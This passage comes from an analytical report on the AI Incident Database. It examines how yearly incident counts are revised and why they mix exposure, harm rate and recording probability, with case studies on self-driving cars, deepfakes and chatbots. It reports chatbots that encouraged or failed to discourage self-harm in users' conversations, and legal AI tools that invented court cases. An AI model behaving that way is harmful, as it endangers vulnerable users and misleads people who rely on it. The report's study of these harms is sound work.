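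In law, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that the main problem was AI that was too "imaginative", typically a tool that invented court cases which lawyers then cited. Incidents caused by overly imaginative AI began to increase after 2022, when generative AI came into wide use. Wei and Zhou's 13 areas do not include legal work. They had no preset list and could have added it, so incidents involving legal work were probably rare or missing in the database they read.

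## What the yearly counts can and cannot show

People who cite the AIID usually quote its yearly total. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The previous edition, *AI Index 2025* (2025), presented the 233 under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI", which treats a count of database entries as a measure of how much harm AI does.

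### Old totals and new ones

A year's total keeps changing after the year ends, because contributors add older events and editors merge or remove entries. Stanford HAI says it prefers the AIID partly for its "stable incident records", but warns in a footnote on the same page that past totals change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series, includes the same warning.

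The revisions can be large. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 for 2024, a 56.4% increase over 2023. That implies a revised 2023 total of about 149, which is about 21% higher than the earlier figure.

The total for 2024 is 233 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. If it had grown between editions at the same rate as the 2023 total, it would have reached about 282. The 2026 edition therefore probably repeated the old 2024 total alongside a newer one, although additions and removals could also have cancelled out.

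This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the 2025 total was only a few months old and late additions will probably raise it too. It is fairer to compare it with a 2024 total of the same age. The 56.4% is the misleading figure, because it compares a new 2024 total with a 2023 total that had had an extra year to grow. The first published totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 123, 233 and 362, so they rose by 89% and then 55%. Growth therefore seems to have slowed, although the two published percentages make it look steady.

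The series can't be extended back through earlier editions, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) used a different collection, called AIAAIC.

Stanford HAI also points out that incidents in the OECD's automated monitor have risen sharply, to a peak of 435 in January 2026. This would be stronger support if the monitor were independent of the AI Incident Database, but Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on largely overlapping sources. A surge of press interest in AI would also raise both counts.

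### What a count is made of

Even a perfectly consistent series would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together, and their relationship can be written as a formula:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the recording probability is the chance that a harmful event passes all six filters. The invented figures below show three ways to get a 55% rise.

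| | Exposure (uses) | Harmful events per million uses | Harmful events | Recording probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, harm rate rises | 100 million | 31 | 3,100 | 10% | 310 |
| Second year, harm rate is flat | 155 million | 20 | 3,100 | 10% | 310 |
| Second year, harm rate falls | 200 million | 10 | 2,000 | 15.5% | 310 |

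In the last row, each use is half as dangerous as before and the total harm has not changed. The count rises only because the database records more of that harm. Someone who sees only the final column can't tell these cases apart. The formula also assumes that each entry stands for one harmful event, which is often untrue in the AIID.

### Self-driving cars

California offers a rare chance to check the database against better records. State law requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, including McGregor, compared these collisions with the AIID's self-driving incidents month by month in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

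The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.199. The team also used fixed rules to sort each month in each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of incidents. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

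The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the AIID's self-driving incidents rose slightly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of press coverage, although the increase was not statistically significant.

The test is less decisive because the two sources cover different things. The AIID incidents come from several states and include Teslas with driver-assistance software, which need a human to supervise them. One 2021 entry is about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a register of collisions would never include such an entry. Lists this different would probably correlate only weakly, even if the press had covered every serious crash in California.

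The comparison of phases also could not have found agreement in 46 of the 85 months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, and the rules give empty months a phase of their own, but according to the paper California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times. That is a third of cases, which is still poor agreement, though chance would produce only about a fifth. The period studied is also unclear, because the paper's stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months rather than 85.

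Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID incidents by California's test mileage for the four years to November 2024. The monthly count was nearly flat while incidents per million miles fell, which they take as a sign that wider use, not growing danger, accounts for the incidents. But the fall does not establish that the cars became safer. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that if the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. The calculation also rests on only 39 incidents and divides incidents from several states by the mileage of one.

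Federal crash reports are better evidence that they did. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports of crashes involving automated cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and the result depends on whether Waymo accounts for 49% or 68% of the industry. The rate falls either way, to about 4.4 or 7.5.

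Abraham and colleagues still think the AIID's entries are useful if experts interpret them, as epidemiologists do with incomplete reports of disease. To demonstrate this, they excluded Tesla incidents, focused on California and chose three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's deployment there, and the dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023. They report that they identified two of the most important shifts in the state's records this way.

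The authors themselves served as the experts in this demonstration, and they had already analysed those records. The paper reports no independent panel. The shifts also match the events only loosely, as the nearest ones came six months before the June 2022 crash and two months before the dragging. This interpretation assumes that developers rarely let their cars become more dangerous. It can therefore show when more cars arrive on the road but, as the authors acknowledge, not whether each car's risk has changed.

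### Deepfakes

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. GitHub is a site where programmers share code and can "star" projects they like. The team halved the weight of stars every two years to allow for ageing software, and adjusted for media attention using data on Google searches for "deepfake".

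They applied this method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and looked for lasting changes in the part of the count that the adjustments didn't explain. They found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The adjusted level stayed higher, on average, for the remaining 43 months, and they call deepfakes "endemic" from March 2022 on.

The paper links the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have first appeared in 2023, more than a year too late to explain it. The date of the break also changes with the method. When the team varied how quickly stars lose weight, the break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. A finer division of the same data puts the main jump in January 2023. It also shows the adjusted level back near its long-term average from February 2025, even though the months that followed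 had more incidents than any other period, at 13.2 a month. That return is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the change as irreversible.

GitHub stars are also a poor measure of exposure to deepfakes, because a fraudster who clones a voice through a commercial website adds no stars. Deepfake incidents have become much more common in the AIID, but the data don't show whether harm has grown faster than use.

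Claims about deepfakes can gain authority as they spread. In a roundup on the AIID's blog covering November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton wrote that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days after the post, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". They describe the post as informal and take the Guardian's calling it a "study" as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements.

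The headline may well be right, but there is better evidence for it than the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams against US residents in 2025. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Even with the FBI's data, Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether the harm rate was rising, because nobody knows how many people scammers approached without success.

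### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated a harm rate for chatbots, which they defined as the share of conversations in which a US user sought support over suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the act or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, compared with the 12 mentioned earlier for 2025. Those 12 were six individual cases, three safety tests that drew out harmful responses, and three descriptions of broad patterns.

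The size of the increase depends on what is counted. Entries rose sixfold and individual cases threefold. When a language model estimated how many harms each entry represented, the total rose at least 5,000-fold, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two grouped entries. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is a count of people at risk, not harmful answers.

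Mengesha and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate from outside sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Roughly 50 million Americans used chatbots in an average week of 2024, so applying that rate gives 75,000 such conversations a week, or about 4 million that year. The estimate for 2025 rose to 12 million because chatbot use grew quickly.

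They then used OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave undesirable answers in such conversations. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Applying these rates gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two thirds. The share of such conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half, from 60% to 33%.

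The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own figures. Both exposure and harm rise with the number of users, so the rate is an average of OpenAI's test results, weighted by monthly chatbot use. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, which may not be typical. The estimate also assumes that competitors' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behaved like ChatGPT, and that the 0.15% figure held throughout both years. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for some of this uncertainty. In their model, a falling harm rate with growing use had a 59% weight and a rising one had 10%, while the remaining 32% was too uncertain to classify.

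If the figures are right, the yearly totals also obscure a decline in harm in late 2025. The figures imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, a much higher peak in the middle of 2025, and 29,000 a week in December 2025. The annual total for 2025 still rose.

### When a rising count is informative

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, and its details may suggest what to measure next. There also can't be fewer harmful events than the database has correctly recorded, so counts set a minimum, though only a rough one because the AIID accepts allegations and near harms. This minimum may also be far too low to be useful, as with six individual chatbot cases compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations.

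Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between years. If the database includes 1% of harmful events in each of two years, a 55% rise in entries means a 55% rise in harmful events. Estimating the harm rate would still require a measure of exposure.

The bias in the AIID as a whole has probably changed over time, because the main contributors' time and interests vary, and the editing rules and public attention have changed. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) noted that tracking had improved as awareness grew, so older incidents may be underreported. That comment was about AIAAIC, but it applies just as well to the AIID. Recent incidents can also be underreported, if newspapers lose interest in deepfake scams once they become common.

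A change in the mix of harms can distort the yearly total even if the probability of recording each kind of harm stays constant. Suppose the database records 2% of deepfake scams and 0.1% of unfair credit decisions. In a year with 1,000 scams and 9,000 unfair decisions, it would record 20 and 9, or 29 incidents. If the next year had 2,000 scams and 8,000 unfair decisions, it would record 40 and 8, or 48 incidents. The count would rise by 66% although the number of harmful events was 10,000 in both years. Deepfakes and fraud have taken a growing share of the AIID, so this effect may explain some of the rise in its yearly totals.

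A stable bias is most plausible for a narrow kind of event that is hard to miss, over a short period in which editors search the same way and apply the same rules. Deaths in driverless car crashes in the United States probably come close.
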